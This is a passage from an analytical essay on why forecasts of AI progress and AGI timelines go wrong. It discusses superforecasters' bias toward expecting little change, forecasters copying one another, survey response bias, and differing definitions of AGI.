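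The direction of their error then changed. In 2025 they had moved their dates later, but in November 2026 they found that AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists the full title of their update, which ends "Will Happen in 2027 After All". A constant personal bias would have kept pushing their forecasts in the same direction. Their errors instead show the variance side of the trade-off between bias and variance, because a group that revises quickly in response to a few noisy measurements will sometimes overshoot and sometimes undershoot.

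Individual predictions have missed by more. *2025 in AI predictions* records one social-media user's forecast of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, by the end of 2025, but the best score was 37.2%. In the same collection, Elon Musk says digital superintelligence might arrive in 2025 or, if not, "next year for sure". By late November 2026 nobody had shown such a system. Bold claims by well-known people are more likely to be collected than dull ones, so a list like this can't show how often forecasters expect too much.

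### One rule, right about hydrogen and wrong about AI

The 2022 tournament offers the best comparison between explanations, because superforecasters answered questions on several subjects. They and the climate experts were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

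The forecasters overestimated air capture by factors of 32 and 60. Exponential-growth bias, the tendency to extend growth in a straight line, would alone have led them to underestimate both fields, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

On all six of these questions, the superforecasters' answers fit a simpler rule, which is to expect less change than the specialists do. The rule made them more accurate than the experts on hydrogen and air capture, but less accurate on the four AI outcomes. People who do well in general forecasting contests have good reason to learn such a rule, because most contest questions are about things that change slowly or don't happen. In this tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat either a formula that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was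 still no sign that it beat trend extrapolation. The institute attributes the formulas' success partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen.

For this group, Gigerenzer's kind of explanation therefore works better than Tversky and Kahneman's. The rule suited the environment where forecasters learned it, and language models were a different environment. If this explanation is right, people should also drop the rule once they notice that it fails, and there is some sign of this. LEAP asked 264 experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at level 8. The experts' average rose by 0.20, to 8.06, and the superforecasters' by 0.39, to 7.89. By 2026 the superforecasters also gave earlier dates than the experts for the eight-hour horizon and for AGI.

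The evidence is weaker than it looks, because six questions are not many and striking comparisons are easy to find among 38. The 2026 panel also may not include the people who forecast in 2022. A proper test would follow the same forecasters across fast-moving and slow-moving fields, ask them beforehand which rule they were using, and check whether those who had just been wrong about AI changed their rule only for AI.

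### Do forecasters copy each other?

Copying would explain why published dates are close together and move at the same time. Survey respondents, prediction-market traders and model builders read the same news, and model builders adjust their results in light of other people's forecasts, as Kokotajlo did. Their methods are therefore less independent than Sarma and colleagues suggest. Sarma and colleagues observe that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and argue that this agreement between independent methods strengthens the signal.

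The surveys contain some evidence against direct copying. Respondents answer a confidential questionnaire alone, and their dates spread over many decades. In the 2022 tournament, participants could see each other's arguments and earn money by persuading others, but few of them changed their minds, according to the institute's report the following year. LEAP's question on AGI encourages conformity more, because answering it well requires predicting when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The question has the same form as the newspaper contest to which Keynes compared investing, which readers won by picking the faces other readers would pick.

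Copying can also be the most accurate method available. ForecastBench, another project of the institute, scores forecasters, most of them AI systems. On some questions it gives them the current prediction market price, which works as the crowd's probability. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August. Among those with enough settled market questions, 442 scored worse than they would have by repeating the price they were given, and none beat it by more than chance could explain.

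This has made the scores harder to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* bases its claim on scores whose uncertainty ranges overlap a good deal. On the market questions, a system can get most of the way to parity by copying the market price well. Copying works because traders lose money when they are wrong, and each settled question shows which traders forecast badly. Published median forecasts for AGI have not been tested this way, so a forecaster who copies one is relying on convention.

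An experiment could measure copying directly. A survey team would show a random half of its respondents the latest published median before they answered, then compare the centre and spread of the two groups' dates. To test whether copying was sensible, the team would repeat the experiment on questions whose answers will be known within a year and see which group was more accurate. No team appears to have done this for AI.

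### Who answers, and what they have to gain

Some errors may come from who answered the surveys rather than from how people think. In 2016, 21% of the invited researchers replied to Grace and colleagues, who compared them with 399 non-respondents and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country. Zhang and colleagues found that respondents to their 2019 survey had published less influential work than non-respondents and were more likely to work at universities. The newest edition of the Grace survey had a 10% response rate, and AI Impacts thinks that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in it, because these companies now publish less at the conferences from which the sample is drawn.

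Those staff see unreleased models, so leaving them out removes some of the best-informed people. It also removes people whose employers benefit from excitement about AI. Portfolio notes that LEAP's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies. Better information and the wish to attract investors would both make company leaders predict early dates. Comparing their public statements with confidential forecasts, or with bets of their own money, would help separate these two influences. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

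Forecasters can also disagree because they define terms differently, not because they expect different futures. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in early October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Under that definition, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Together, about two thirds thought AGI had arrived or would arrive within five years.

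LEAP's definition is much stricter. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Given such agreement, the median year is 2050, and the chance reaches 75% by 2065. The unconditional chance reaches 50% around 2057, when the conditional chance is 62.5% (0.5/0.8).

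Differences in how strictly the target is defined don't fully explain why forecasts differ. The researchers surveyed in AI Impacts' newest edition gave 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply, including physical tasks. Their date is about 15 years earlier than LEAP's, even though their target is harder. The surveys also differ in their samples and in their requirements for panel agreement. Sarma and colleagues add that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they use the same definition. Neither definitions nor missing information can be the main cause of disagreement among such people, so they must weigh the evidence differently or start from different priors.

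Forecasters may have been asked a different question from the one readers have in mind. A summary of LEAP's first results said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP* objected that this misreported the answers because the question had been framed differently, and the institute corrected it.

### No track record on AGI

Every error described so far concerns test scores, narrower milestones or inconsistent answers. Experts have no such record on AGI itself, as the RAND review points out. The near-term results of the 2022 tournament also don't show whose long-term forecasts to rely on. Accuracy on the 38 settled questions, which included AI benchmarks and hydrogen prices, had almost no correlation with people's views on the risk by 2100.

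The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Under Bayes' rule, an affirmation would favour the experts by a factor of nine, but the lack of one would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09, which would barely change the two groups' relative credibility.
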